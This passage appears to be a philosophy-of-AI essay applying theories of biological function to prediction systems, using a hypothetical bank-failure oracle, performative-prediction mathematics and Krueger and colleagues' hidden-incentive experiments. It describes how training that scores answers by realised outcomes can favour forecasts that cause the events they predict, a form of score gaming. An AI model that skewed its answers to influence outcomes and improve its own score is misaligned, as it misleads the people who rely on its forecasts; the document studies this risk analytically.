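Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to obey the ban, which is to split the objective into one part for explaining the past and another for predicting the future. The second part can use the network's learned beliefs about the past, but a stop-gradient prevents errors in predicting the future from changing those beliefs. They have not yet worked out whether this is enough for formal invariance.

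### Predicting an effect and being selected for it

Under the ban, a predictor can still learn about the effects of its own answers. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The surrounding software then asks the Predictor how likely harm would be if the user saw this figure and if the user saw nothing. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of harm from releasing the figure at 30%. The software treats this as far too high and withholds the answer.

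Here the Predictor has forecast an effect of its own output, and the software has acted on the forecast. But the Predictor's training did not favour answers that led to less harm. Its 30% estimate has the function of matching the chance of harm, just as its 55% estimate has the function of matching the chance that the steps work. Preventing harm is a function of the software, and that function comes from the designers who wrote the rule.

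The bank oracle could learn about its effects in a similar way. The archive may contain banks that failed after a newspaper or a ratings agency issued a warning, and a network could learn from these cases that warnings start runs. It might then give a good answer when asked how likely a run would be if the journalist printed 0.4. These records are about the effects of forecasts, but none of the oracle's answers in training could change the records.

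A system can also be selected for its effects without predicting them. A scorecard with three weights contains nothing about depositors, but if speculators chose it because its figures set off withdrawals, those figures would have the function of causing withdrawals, at least on theories that don't require copying. So if we found that a network can predict bank runs, we would still not know whether its answers have the function of causing them.

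Asking about effects is difficult in practice because an archive usually records what followed one forecast, not what would have followed another. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the predictor how probable an event would be if it had given a particular answer, then repeating the question for different answers. They say making these counterfactual estimates accurate is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which predictions influence what happens and adding the results to the dataset. This seems compatible with the ban if both the results enter as records to explain and nobody keeps a predictor because its toy predictions turned out well.

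Critics doubt that a system built this way would be as safe as its designers hope. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts the same kind of alignment failures as in AI agents, and questions how an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 paper's proposal at least does not depend on the AI lacking a self-model, because it requires the Predictor to answer questions about what its own deployed answers would cause.

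Another worry is that the difference between predicting and acting may lie only in how people use the output. If developers train a network to rate chess moves accurately, anyone can turn it into a chess player by always making the move it rates highest. Fornasiere and colleagues accept something close to this, since they say the software around a language model can easily give it goals. The argument from fixed targets is also compatible with this, because playing the highest-rated moves does not change why the network rates them as it does. The ratings may, however, get a further function from the player who uses them.

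The argument also leaves open whether a network might acquire goals that its training did not select for. On LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues write that their Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. They later put this more carefully in the July 2026 text of the paper, writing that it "is given no stake". Training on fixed targets gives the oracle no reward for a run on the bank. But an unwanted tendency could still come through training, just as black balls reached the bottom of Sober's toy although nothing selected for blackness. The paper therefore adds a separate argument, about how rare dangerous predictors are, to bound the chance that training produces one.

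## Functions that come from language, designers and users

Training on archived banks does not give the oracle's answers the function of influencing what depositors do, but an answer's history includes more than its training. If a language model replies to the journalist with "Withdraw your money", the words and grammar of the reply are much older than the model. Engineers built the model for some purpose, and the journalist had a reason for asking. Any of these could give the reply a function that the training did not select for.

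### Words that last because of what they do

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, applies the theory of proper functions to language. People seldom copy whole sentences, but they copy words and grammatical patterns. Speakers keep using a pattern because it has had effects on hearers that the speakers want to produce again. Hearers keep responding in the usual way because this benefits them often enough, and each habit depends on the other. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* explains that Millikan calls the functions of such patterns stabilising functions, because they encourage speakers and hearers to carry on as before.

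On this view, the function of an imperative such as "Close the door" is to get the hearer to comply, and the function of a declarative sentence such as "The door is open" is to give the hearer a true belief. The belief has to be true because people could not learn to understand a language if too much of what they heard in it was false. Neither kind of sentence has to succeed every time. Orders stay in use because enough people obey them, even though many people don't.

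The imperative's function is relational, like that of the chameleon's skin, because an imperative is supposed to get the hearer to do whatever its words describe. "Withdraw your money" is supposed to get the reader to withdraw money, even if nobody has written that sentence before.

The model's reply has this function only if the model reproduces the pattern. An ant that happened to trace "Withdraw your money" on a beach would not be reproducing anything, because nobody's use of those words influenced its path. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* argues that a language model is different because its training text records people using words for particular purposes. The model becomes sensitive to the factors that lead people to use a word, including what the word does for them. On Millikan's theory, the words don't need an accompanying intention, so it does not matter whether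 the model has intentions.

The paper contrasts this with a bi-gram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before. Such a model would print "your" after "withdraw" without representing why people write either word, so the paper holds that the words' functions do not help to explain its output. This seems too strict by Millikan's test for copying, which is whether the copy would have differed if the original had. If English speakers had always said "remove" where they now say "withdraw", the bi-gram model would print "remove", so it copies words. It does not reliably copy the imperative pattern, because it does not take the whole sentence into account. Its words could therefore have functions even when its sentences do not.

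Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that these models cannot plausibly have. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, argues, however, that a model can inherit the reference of at least names and certain other terms from its training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses the text only as data about which words follow which, and does not process it as sentences. It compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say.

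This objection matters here too, since a count of the word "and" is not a copy of any book. But a language model does more than report statistics. It prints new instances of words, and which words it prints depends on which words people have used. A photocopier also works through something quite unlike writing, a pattern of electric charge, and the result is still a copy. As for intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right about literal meaning, but that would not affect the reply's function, because Millikan's definition of function concerns only the history of the form.

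If we accept Millikan's theory of language, "Withdraw your money" has the function of getting its reader to withdraw money. But if the model had written "Leave your money where it is", that reply would have had the function of getting the reader to leave it there. The history of the imperative explains why the model can produce sentences of this kind, but not why it recommended withdrawing the money rather than leaving it. That history therefore gives us no reason to think that the model tends to cause bank runs.

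The same reasoning applies to forecasts. "The chance of failure is 40 per cent" is a declarative sentence, so it has the function of giving the reader a true belief about the bank. That belief is a consequence of the answer, so an answer in English has at least one function that concerns its consequences, even if no reader played any part in the model's training. It is less clear that the bank oracle's bare figure of 0.4 gets any function from language. When the newspaper prints the figure, it is the journalist's sentence that has this function.

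### A network that copies an agent

A network can copy a whole way of behaving from a system that learned from the effects of its actions. Butlin considers a network that learns from labels to mimic a system trained by reinforcement learning.

Suppose a bank uses reinforcement learning to train a system that answers worried customers. The system gets a reward if the customer still has an account a month later. It can open the conversation by stating the bank's risk of failure or by explaining deposit insurance, which repays savers if a bank fails. The explanation earns no reward directly, but customers who hear it tend to ask calmer questions, and these customers more often keep their accounts. The training credits the reward to the opening that led to it. Eventually the system opens with insurance in 95 per cent of conversations. It opens with the risk in the rest because the developers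 make it keep trying alternatives.

The developers then record 1,000 of these conversations and use them to train a second network, the mimic. The inputs are the customers' messages and the labels are the first system's openings. The records omit what the customers did with their accounts, so the loss measures only how well the mimic's openings match the recorded ones. The mimic learns to open with insurance.

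Butlin mainly asks whether such a mimic is an agent, and answers that it is not, because its learning took no account of the effects of its outputs. But Butlin concedes that in one sense the mimic produces its outputs because of their effects, since those effects explain why the original system produced them. In Butlin's view, the effects explain the mimic's behaviour only through the origin of the training data.

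The effects on customers influence the mimic, but only through the records. If customers started to find talk of insurance alarming after the developers had made the records, the mimic's training would not change. If customers had always found it alarming, the first system would have learned a different opening, and the mimic would have copied that one.

Butlin's point about blind copying is a poor reason to deny that the mimic's openings have the function of keeping customers, even if it may be a good reason to deny that the mimic is an agent. Cells copy genes blindly too, and copy a gene for a weak heart as faithfully as one for a strong heart. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, relies on this fact to argue against explaining an organ's presence by its effects. Many single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, which expels excess water and keeps them from bursting.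 Some marine species have one too, although seawater draws water out of them. Cummins says an organism has the vacuole because its genes specify one, whatever the vacuole does in that environment.

Etiological theorists answer that what the organ did for ancestors helped to determine which genes were available to copy. If they say this about vacuoles, they can hardly object that the mimic copies blindly. The first system tried both openings and settled on insurance because customers stayed, and the mimic's openings are copies of the ones it settled on. These copies seem to meet Millikan's conditions, and even the strong theory's requirement that there were rivals.

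Someone who sides with Butlin could reply that hearts remain under selection in every generation, whereas nobody tests the mimic's openings on customers. If a third network copied the mimic, and a fourth copied the third, the opening would resemble a trait that selection had long ago stopped maintaining. Godfrey-Smith, who ties function to recent selection, would presumably say that the opening had lost its function. One round of copying seems too few for that, though the theory does not specify how many rounds it would take.

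Distinguishing the opening from the network that produces it resolves much of the disagreement. Training kept the mimic's weights because they matched the records, so the network's function is to match the first system's behaviour. The opening about insurance is copied from one that lasted because it kept customers, so its function is to keep customers. When these functions conflict, the mimic matches the records. It would probably open with the risk about 5 per cent of the time, because about 50 of the recorded conversations start that way, even though those openings were only experiments. If it produced a better opening than either of these, that would count as an error in training.

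The mimic also shows a limit of the argument from fixed targets. Its labels were fixed before it produced anything, so it was trained only for accuracy. But the labels were answers that had persisted because of their effects on customers, so the training still passed on a behaviour that exists because of those effects. The bank oracle does not have this problem, because its labels record whether banks failed, not answers that people kept because of their effects on readers.

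Text from the internet is more like the mimic's records. Fraudsters who warn people that their accounts will close within the hour presumably keep the wordings that people fall for. A model that learns from these messages may reproduce wordings whose function is to deceive people. This is more worrying than the imperative in "Withdraw your money", because the fraudsters chose between particular wordings, so the effects on victims help to explain why the message is urgent instead of calm.

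### What the designers wanted

Wright thought that an artefact could have a function it never performed. If a car's windshield-washer button is broken when the car leaves the factory and nobody repairs it, the button's function is still to work the washer, because somebody designed it to do that.

Cummins points out that a designed part is there at most because the designer believed it would work, even when it does work. An engineer who believed the button would operate the windshield washer would have put it on the dashboard whether or not the belief was true. A broken button therefore raises the same difficulty for Wright's formula as a diseased heart.

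Millikan can explain the button's function as a derived function. On her theory, an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends. The engineer makes the button to carry out an intention, so the button inherits the function of working the washer. It has this function even if it fails to work the washer and is not a copy of an earlier button.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly argues that a language model has the function of giving true sentences that are relevant to a query, because its designers intended it to. It compares the model to a thermostat that displays the temperature and a printer that reports a low cartridge. Neither device has intentions, but people designed both to state truths, and they do so when they work properly.

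Suppose a government agency builds the bank oracle to help regulators prevent bank failures. An answer inherits one of the oracle's derived functions only if the oracle performs that function by producing the answer. The agency planned for the oracle to help prevent failures by giving regulators accurate figures, so each figure inherits this purpose. Even a figure for a sound bank inherits it, because it helps regulators focus on other banks. If the agency's director also wanted the oracle in order to win a larger budget, the answers would not inherit that purpose if simply owning an oracle was meant to win the budget.

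The answer to the journalist is a harder case because the agency never planned for newspapers to use the oracle. One could say that the figure's function is to help regulators but that it has gone to the wrong person, like a misdelivered letter. The figure could still perform this function if a regulator read the newspaper.

The purpose belongs to the agency, not the oracle, and no particular employee needs to have it in mind. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both named Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank sends automatic messages that begin with "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, because the shared arrangement between the bank and its customers is enough to secure the reference. An agency's purpose might attach to an oracle's answers in a similar way. But people who build a system together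 often want different things from it. If the engineers hope to protect depositors and the sponsor hopes to protect bank shareholders, the answers may have both functions, and the theory gives no way to rank them.

A designer's or user's purpose may have no influence on the figure an oracle gives. Suppose an investment fund builds a second oracle to set off runs on banks it has bet against, using the same code, archive and random starting weights as the agency. The two oracles will give the same answer to every question, but the agency's answers are for preventing bank failures and the fund's are for causing them. The designers' purposes explain why each oracle exists and who sees its figures, while the training explains why the figure is 0.4, even if 0.6 would suit the fund better.

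This would change if the fund acted on its purpose during development, for example by choosing the checkpoint that most overstated the risk. The purpose would then help explain the figures as well, but the oracle would no longer have been selected for accuracy alone.

### Consumers, and signals that both describe and direct

In Millikan's theory, a representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it and whose success depends on the representation being right. Papineau illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys run into a tree when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. The responses determine what each call represents, because a call is true when the response to it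 would help the monkeys survive.

Millikan also distinguishes representations that describe from those that direct, using an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's. A list of groceries can tell you what to buy or record what you have bought. If the list does not match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is for shopping and in the list when it is a record. The function of a directive representation is to guide its consumer to make the world match it, while a descriptive one helps its consumer in the proper way only if the world already matches it.

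Some representations both describe the world and direct action. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come and eat. The call has the function of bringing the chicks, and they can eat only if there is food where she is. Millikan names such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She thinks they are more primitive than beliefs or desires. A chick responds directly to the call, without first forming a belief about the food, recalling that it wants to eat and working out what to do.

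Millikan finds the same double function in human language. An officer who tells a soldier "You will report at six" is both giving an order and saying what will happen. Often only the history of a sentence shows whether it is meant to direct someone's actions. Millikan imagines putting a sign on her own road that reads "This road is legally closed". If she modelled it on ordinary descriptions, it only describes the road, and does so falsely. If she modelled it on the declarations that people with the authority to close roads use to close them, it is also supposed to keep drivers out.

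A language model could write "Customers will withdraw their savings by Friday", which might be a forecast or an instruction from a bank that is closing its branches. A person who wrote this would normally be copying one kind of use or the other. The model has learned from both, and perhaps neither alone explains why it produced the sentence. In principle, developers could test this by retraining the model on data that contains no instructions of this form and checking whether it still produced such sentences in the same situations.

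An ordinary depositor who reads the oracle's figure of 0.4 forms a belief about the bank, combines it with a wish to keep their savings, and decides what to do, so the figure does not direct them. But if a company's treasurer installs a program that moves cash out of any bank with a figure above 0.3, the program forms no beliefs, and the figure leads straight to a transfer, much as the hen's call leads straight to the chicks' running.

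But a direct link to action is not enough to make the figure directive. Hens call as they do partly because earlier calls brought chicks to food, whereas the oracle returns 0.4 because of how archived banks fared. The treasurer's program is more like a fox that has learned to come when it hears the hen, even though the call's function is not to summon foxes. If someone had designed the oracle and the program together, the figure would have the designed function of directing transfers, but the archive would still determine its value.

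The oracle's figures may not have had a consumer during training. Only the program that calculated the loss used them, and that program works equally well whether the figures are right or wrong. On a strict reading of Millikan's theory, the figures might not represent anything until they have consumers of the right kind. People might then keep the oracle because they liked the results of using it, but that would be a further process of selection, one that responded to effects.

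A user can also give a single answer a purpose. Millikan holds that a speaker's intention can give words a function on one occasion, in addition to the function they have in the language. The two functions can conflict, as when a liar uses a declarative sentence to produce a false belief. If a user asks a language model for a message that will persuade customers to leave a bank, then posts it, the message has the function of getting customers to leave because the user intended it to.

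This purpose shapes the answer itself, unlike the fund's purpose in building its oracle, because the user's request is part of the model's input. If the user had asked for a calming message, the model would have written something else. If the model has the function of writing what users ask for, the request is like the carpet under Millikan's chameleon, and the message has the derived function of doing what the user requested. Users can shape the bank oracle's answers much less, because the journalist can choose the question but cannot ask for an alarming answer.

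### The role an answer plays in a system

Cummins rejects the assumption that a function explains why a thing is there. In science, Cummins argues, functions explain what a larger system can do. An assembly line can make a complicated product because each worker or machine performs a simpler task and the tasks come in a certain order. A worker can do many things, but their function on the line is whatever helps to explain how the line makes the product. In slightly simplified form, Cummins's definition is:

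x has the function of doing F in system s, relative to an analysis of how s is able to do G, if

- x is able to do F in s, and
- the analysis correctly explains how s is able to do G, partly by citing x's ability to do F.

Suppose a regulator's office can catch weak banks early. The oracle supplies figures, an operator sends inspectors to any bank with a figure above 0.3, and the inspectors examine its books. The figures help explain this ability because they determine which banks the operator sends inspectors to, so that is their function in the office. They would have the same function however the oracle was trained, even if its weights had arisen by chance.

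The figures can have different functions relative to other systems. A newspaper, its readers and a bank together have the capacity for a bank run. If we explain this capacity partly by the figures' ability to alarm people, alarming people is their function relative to that explanation.

Cummins does not think every such explanation is worth giving. It is most useful when what the parts do is much simpler than what the whole does, or different in kind, so that the parts' organisation explains most of what the whole does. The heart's thumping contributes to the noise of the circulation, but there is little point in calling this a function, because the part and the whole do much the same kind of thing. If each depositor just read the figure and left, a run would be only the sum of many withdrawals, and talk of functions would add little. It would add more if depositors also watched one another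 and the bank had to sell assets at a loss to repay them. Cummins accepts that this is a matter of degree.

Millikan finds Cummins's notion of function illuminating but denies that it captures purpose. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, yet they are not for producing rain. Cummins's definition also requires a thing to be able to perform its function. If the operator never looked at the oracle's figures and could not be steered by them, the figures would not have the function of steering the operator. On Millikan's theory, they could have this function even while failing to perform it.

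Cummins mentions a way that users can give things functions in the everyday sense. In one example, a piece of a ruined building fell onto a mosaic and stuck there, and local people have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Standard use may make telling the time its function, although it is not there because it tells the time. Depositors could come to use the oracle's figures this way, treating anything above 0.3 as a signal to leave. Knowing this would help a bank predict what will happen if its figure rises from 0.25 to 0.35, but not whether the oracle will raise it.

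## When answers change what they are scored on

If depositors withdraw their money whenever the oracle's figure for their bank is above 0.3, the figure affects whether the bank fails. This doesn't affect the training of an oracle that learned only from archived data. But developers usually want recent data, and sooner or later they will score the oracle on banks whose depositors had read its figures. The labels then depend partly on the oracle's answers, so the argument from fixed targets no longer applies.

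Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). In their example, a lender who predicts that an applicant may default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Whether such an influence becomes part of what a prediction is for depends on how the score changes the system.

### Two banks

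Suppose that the printed figure q affects the chance p that the journalist's bank will fail, as follows:

p(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q

If the newspaper prints a probability of 0 that the bank will fail, the bank has a 20% chance of failing, and if it prints 1, the chance is 70%. If it prints q, the chance is p(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q. An answer is self-consistent if it is still right after people have read it, so that p(q) = q. Solving q = 0.2 + 0.5q gives q = 0.4.

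To get the expected Brier loss, we weight the loss in each outcome by its probability:

L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

Putting 0.2 + 0.5q in place of p gives

L(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q − 0.4q − q² + q² = 0.2 + 0.1q

The expected loss is therefore 0.24 at the self-consistent answer but only 0.20 at q = 0. The oracle scores best by putting the bank's chance of failure at zero, although the bank then has a 20% chance of failing.

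This is possible because even a perfectly accurate figure has an expected loss of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of failure, and this loss is largest when p is one half. An answer of 0 lowers the chance of failure from 0.4 to 0.2, which reduces p(1 − p) from 0.24 to 0.16. The answer is then off by 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss. The total is 0.20, which is less than 0.24, so the oracle scores better with a less accurate answer because the outcome is more predictable.

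Now take a riskier bank, with p(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. Its self-consistent answer is 0.6, and the same substitution gives

L(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q − 0.6q − q² + q² = 0.3 − 0.1q

The loss is 0.24 if the newspaper prints 0.6 and 0.20 if it prints 1. The best-scoring answer is now that the bank will certainly fail, and printing it makes failure 80% likely, compared with 30% if the newspaper had printed 0.

With this amount of influence, the best-scoring answer jumps from 0 to 1 when the chance of failure at q = 0 passes 25%, although nobody designed the score to have this threshold. A bank at 24% gets an answer of 0 and keeps its 24% chance of failing, while a bank at 26% gets an answer of 1, which raises its chance to 76%.

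The best answers are this extreme only because the influence is large. Suppose instead that p(q) = 0.36 + 0.1q, which again makes 0.4 self-consistent. The best-scoring answer is then 0.3875, and its expected loss is only about 0.0001 lower than that of 0.4. Developers would need to compare the two answers on well over a million banks to detect the difference reliably.

### The influence term

The expected loss can also be written as the squared error plus the unpredictability that remains:

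L(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Since p depends on q, differentiating with respect to q gives

dL/dq = 2(q − p)(1 − p′) + p′(1 − 2p)

where p′ is how fast the chance of failure rises with the printed figure, 0.5 for both banks. Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain p′ gives the same derivative in a more useful form:

dL/dq = 2(q − p) + p′(1 − 2q)

The first part, 2(q − p), is how the expected loss would change if we moved the answer while the chance of failure stayed fixed. The rest, p′(1 − 2q), is the influence term, which is the change that comes from the answer altering the outcome. At a self-consistent answer the first part is zero, so only the influence term remains. For the journalist's bank it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so a lower answer would score better. For the riskier bank it is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.1, so a higher answer would score better.

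When a higher figure makes failure more likely, the influence term pushes answers away from one half and towards certainty. When a warning helps to prevent what it predicts, the term pushes answers towards one half. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give those pupils extra help. Similarly, a regulator might support banks whose predicted chance of failure is high, so that p(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q. The self-consistent answer is still 0.4, but the best-scoring one is 0.425, slightly nearer to one half.

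#### Which updates include it

An ordinary gradient step leaves the influence term out. The program takes the answer it gave and the outcome that followed, and calculates the slope 2(q − y) as if y would have been the same whatever the answer. Averaged over many similar banks, this is 2(q − p). For the journalist's bank it comes to

2(q − 0.2 − 0.5q) = q − 0.4

which is zero only at 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance. An oracle that starts at 0 moves to 0.04, then 0.076, and after fifty steps is at about 0.398. Individual labels would make the path less smooth, but it would have the same destination. The best-scoring answer of 0 exerts no pull on it at all.

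*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for proper scoring rules generally. An earlier forum post by Treutlein and Hudson, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, named the mechanism after the stop-gradient, which here keeps the calculation from following the answer's effect on the outcome. Nobody has to add one deliberately in this case, because the program has no formula for how depositors react and so can't differentiate through their reactions.

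Other training methods include the influence term without needing such a formula. Suppose the oracle returns 0.3 for some banks like the journalist's and 0.5 for others, chosen at random, and the developers reward each answer according to the loss it received. The average losses will be 0.23 and 0.25, respectively, so training makes 0.3 more common. If the oracle keeps trying nearby figures, training keeps lowering its answer until it reaches 0. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, work this way. A search over training settings does too, if it ranks the settings by their oracles' accumulated scores.

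| Process | Journalist's bank | Riskier bank | Influence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps that treat each outcome as a fixed label | 0.4 | 0.6 | Left out |
| Rewarding trial answers by realised score | 0 | 1 | Included |
| Choosing among versions by realised score | 0, if a version returns it | 1, if a version returns it | Included |

All three processes use the Brier loss, and all three may use outcomes that the oracle influenced, but they compare different things. A gradient step compares the answer with nearby answers against the same outcome, whereas selection by realised score compares answers that are each scored against the outcomes that followed them. Only selection by realised score can favour an answer because of what it did to the bank, so only it selects for that effect.

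### Stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that result from deploying it, so that retraining would return the same model. They call it performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the data its own deployment produced. For the journalist's bank, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal.

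Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, with numbers that fit their formulas, the chance of heads is 0.6 plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. The stable forecast is about 63%, which is also the actual chance of heads once somebody announces it. The optimal forecast is 70%. As with the riskier bank, this forecast has the lower loss even though it is wrong, since announcing it raises the chance of heads only to 65%.

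The paper's main results concern retraining, in which the developers publish a figure, wait for the outcomes, fit a new figure to them and publish that. For the journalist's bank, starting from 0, the figures are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on, halving the distance to 0.4 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the loss is suitably curved and people do not react too strongly. For a single figure under the Brier loss, the condition is that p changes by less than q does.

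Otherwise, retraining may never settle. For example, a regulator might rescue every bank whose predicted probability of failure is at least 0.5 and let the others fail. If the oracle predicts 0 for every bank, they all fail, and retraining moves the prediction to 1. The regulator then rescues them all, and retraining moves the prediction back to 0. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that a stable answer may not exist.

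They also prove a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. For each of our two banks, the limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. That is a large gap for a probability, so the theorem gives little reassurance when readers react strongly.

Changing the scoring rule cannot fully remove the gap. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier loss, has cases where the only self-consistent answer is not the best-scoring one. For yes-or-no questions, they can construct rules that bring the best-scoring answer arbitrarily close to accuracy, provided the answer's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But these rules penalize an error at one probability vastly more than the same error at another, and a system trained on them might predict badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule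 can make the gap arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated influence, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

Researchers disagree about whether self-consistent or optimal answers are better. Oesterheld and colleagues favour self-consistent answers because people can rely on them. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can have a much higher loss than optimal ones, and develop methods for minimising the loss directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues also consider the optimum typically more desirable because its loss is lower. Preferring the optimum makes sense for somebody who cares only about the loss. But any method that finds the optimum must account for the influence term, so it would give the bank oracle's answers a function that its developers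 may not have intended.

### An outer loop that finds the influence

Developers could also introduce the influence term by accident, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed with very small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden from a learner if acting on it would improve the score but the learner behaves as though it were absent. They wanted to know which changes to training would reveal such an incentive to the learner.

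In their supervised test, a network repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected squared error in the current round. But if the network predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and makes the next round easier. The network passes if it keeps predicting zero.

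The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The agent learns by REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that Krueger and colleagues set to count only the current round's reward. An agent that ignores the future, as intended, should therefore learn to defect.

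With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained as before, on the same loss or reward, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed. The supervised learners predicted figures above 0.5, and the agents cooperated with their future selves.

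The failures occurred even when the outer loop acted after every round and used only that round's score, so access to the results of many rounds can't fully explain them. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was responding to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so is benefiting now. The outer loop then copies cooperators because their earlier cooperation raised their current scores, without any calculation about the future.

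Two control experiments support this. When REINFORCE also served as the outer loop, summing rewards over an interval, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one round, as expected if looking ahead were the cause. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In three of the five runs shown, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although it too counted only the current reward. Its estimates mixed the reward for an action with the benefit of having taken the same action just before.

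This matters for function because population-based training copies weights. Surviving learners are copies of earlier ones that did better than their rivals because of how they affected later rounds. This meets Millikan's copying requirement, and Buller's strong theory, more clearly than gradient descent does. On either theory, predicting more than 0.5 could have the function of making the next round easier, even though the inner training opposed that prediction at every step.

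The bank case also differs from the tests in its timing, which makes it more worrying. In both tests, the benefit arrives one round after the action, so a learner that ignores later rounds can miss it. The bank's failure affects the score of the same answer that helped cause it. A method like REINFORCE would credit the answer with that score even if it ignored everything afterwards, so shortsighted training would not keep the influence term out.

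Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping. Learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the benefits of each learner's action go to the next learner. This brought behaviour close to normal in both tests, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and an outer loop acting every round. Swapping would not help with the bank oracle, because the answer and its effect belong to the same bank.

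It also failed in a third experiment, a simulated news service whose recommendations changed both what users liked and who stayed. Population-based training reached higher accuracy sooner and changed users more. When Krueger and colleagues compared systems of equal accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy, and changed them less below that. These toy settings were all built to contain the incentive, so the experiments show that an outer loop can find an influence but give little evidence of how often one will in practice.

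### Self-confirming answers

Gradient steps with fixed labels do not select for influence, but an answer can still last because of its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues have an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The chance of a run depends on the printed figure:

p(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The last product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these is self-consistent, but the middle one is unstable. If the oracle's first figure is 0.5, the chance of a run is 0.476, and repeated retraining lowers the figure to 0.1. If the first figure is 0.7, the chance is 0.718, and retraining raises it to 0.9. The same bank's chance of a run therefore settles at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on whether the first figure is below or above 0.6.

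Suppose the figure has settled at 0.9. Many depositors who read it run, and the outcomes confirm it, so retraining does not change it. If it had frightened nobody, the outcomes would have been different and retraining would have changed it. The figure is there because it causes runs, and the runs are a consequence of its being there, so both of Wright's clauses hold, as they did for Boorse's leaking hose.

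However, whether retraining changes a figure depends only on the gap between the figure and the outcomes that follow it, so causing runs did not give 0.9 its advantage over other answers. The gap is zero at both 0.9 and 0.1, and retraining preserves the alarming answer and the calming one equally. The same is true away from equilibrium. For the journalist's bank, a figure of 0.2 leads to a 30% chance of failure, and a figure of 0.6 leads to a 50% chance. The gap is 0.1 in both cases, so gradient steps correct both figures at the same speed, although 0.6 does much more harm. If training were selecting for or against runs, it would treat the two figures differently.

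Retraining replaced 0.7 and kept 0.9 because 0.9 matched its outcomes better. On a generous view of selection, the earlier figures count as alternatives that 0.9 outlasted. But this is selection for matching, in Sober's sense, even though the figure's influence on the outcomes helped to produce the match. Retraining would also have kept a figure of 0.9 for a bank that was going to have a run anyway, and it would have replaced a figure that caused many runs without matching their frequency.

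This case is still harder than the leaking hose. If the developers start from the old weights, each retrained version inherits its disposition from the one before. Earlier answers of 0.9 caused runs, the runs became labels, and the labels helped to preserve the disposition. On Buller's weak theory, which does not require selection among rival variants, it is hard to see why causing runs would not be a function of the answer. Anyone who wants to deny that it is one has a reason to prefer the strong theory.

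This does not refute the claim about accuracy-only training, since here the answer affects its own target. But it does show that the companion claim is true only of processes that compare alternatives by their different effects. Retraining on influenced outcomes keeps or changes answers partly because of their effects, yet on the strong theory it does not give them the function of producing those effects.

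Self-confirming answers can do great damage even without that function. Under the same bank-run rule, a process that did select by realised score would be even worse, because the expected Brier loss is lowest at q = 1, where the chance of a run is about 95%. Such a process would favour this answer even if the oracle had started at 0.1, as long as somebody tried it.

### Choosing a checkpoint after deployment

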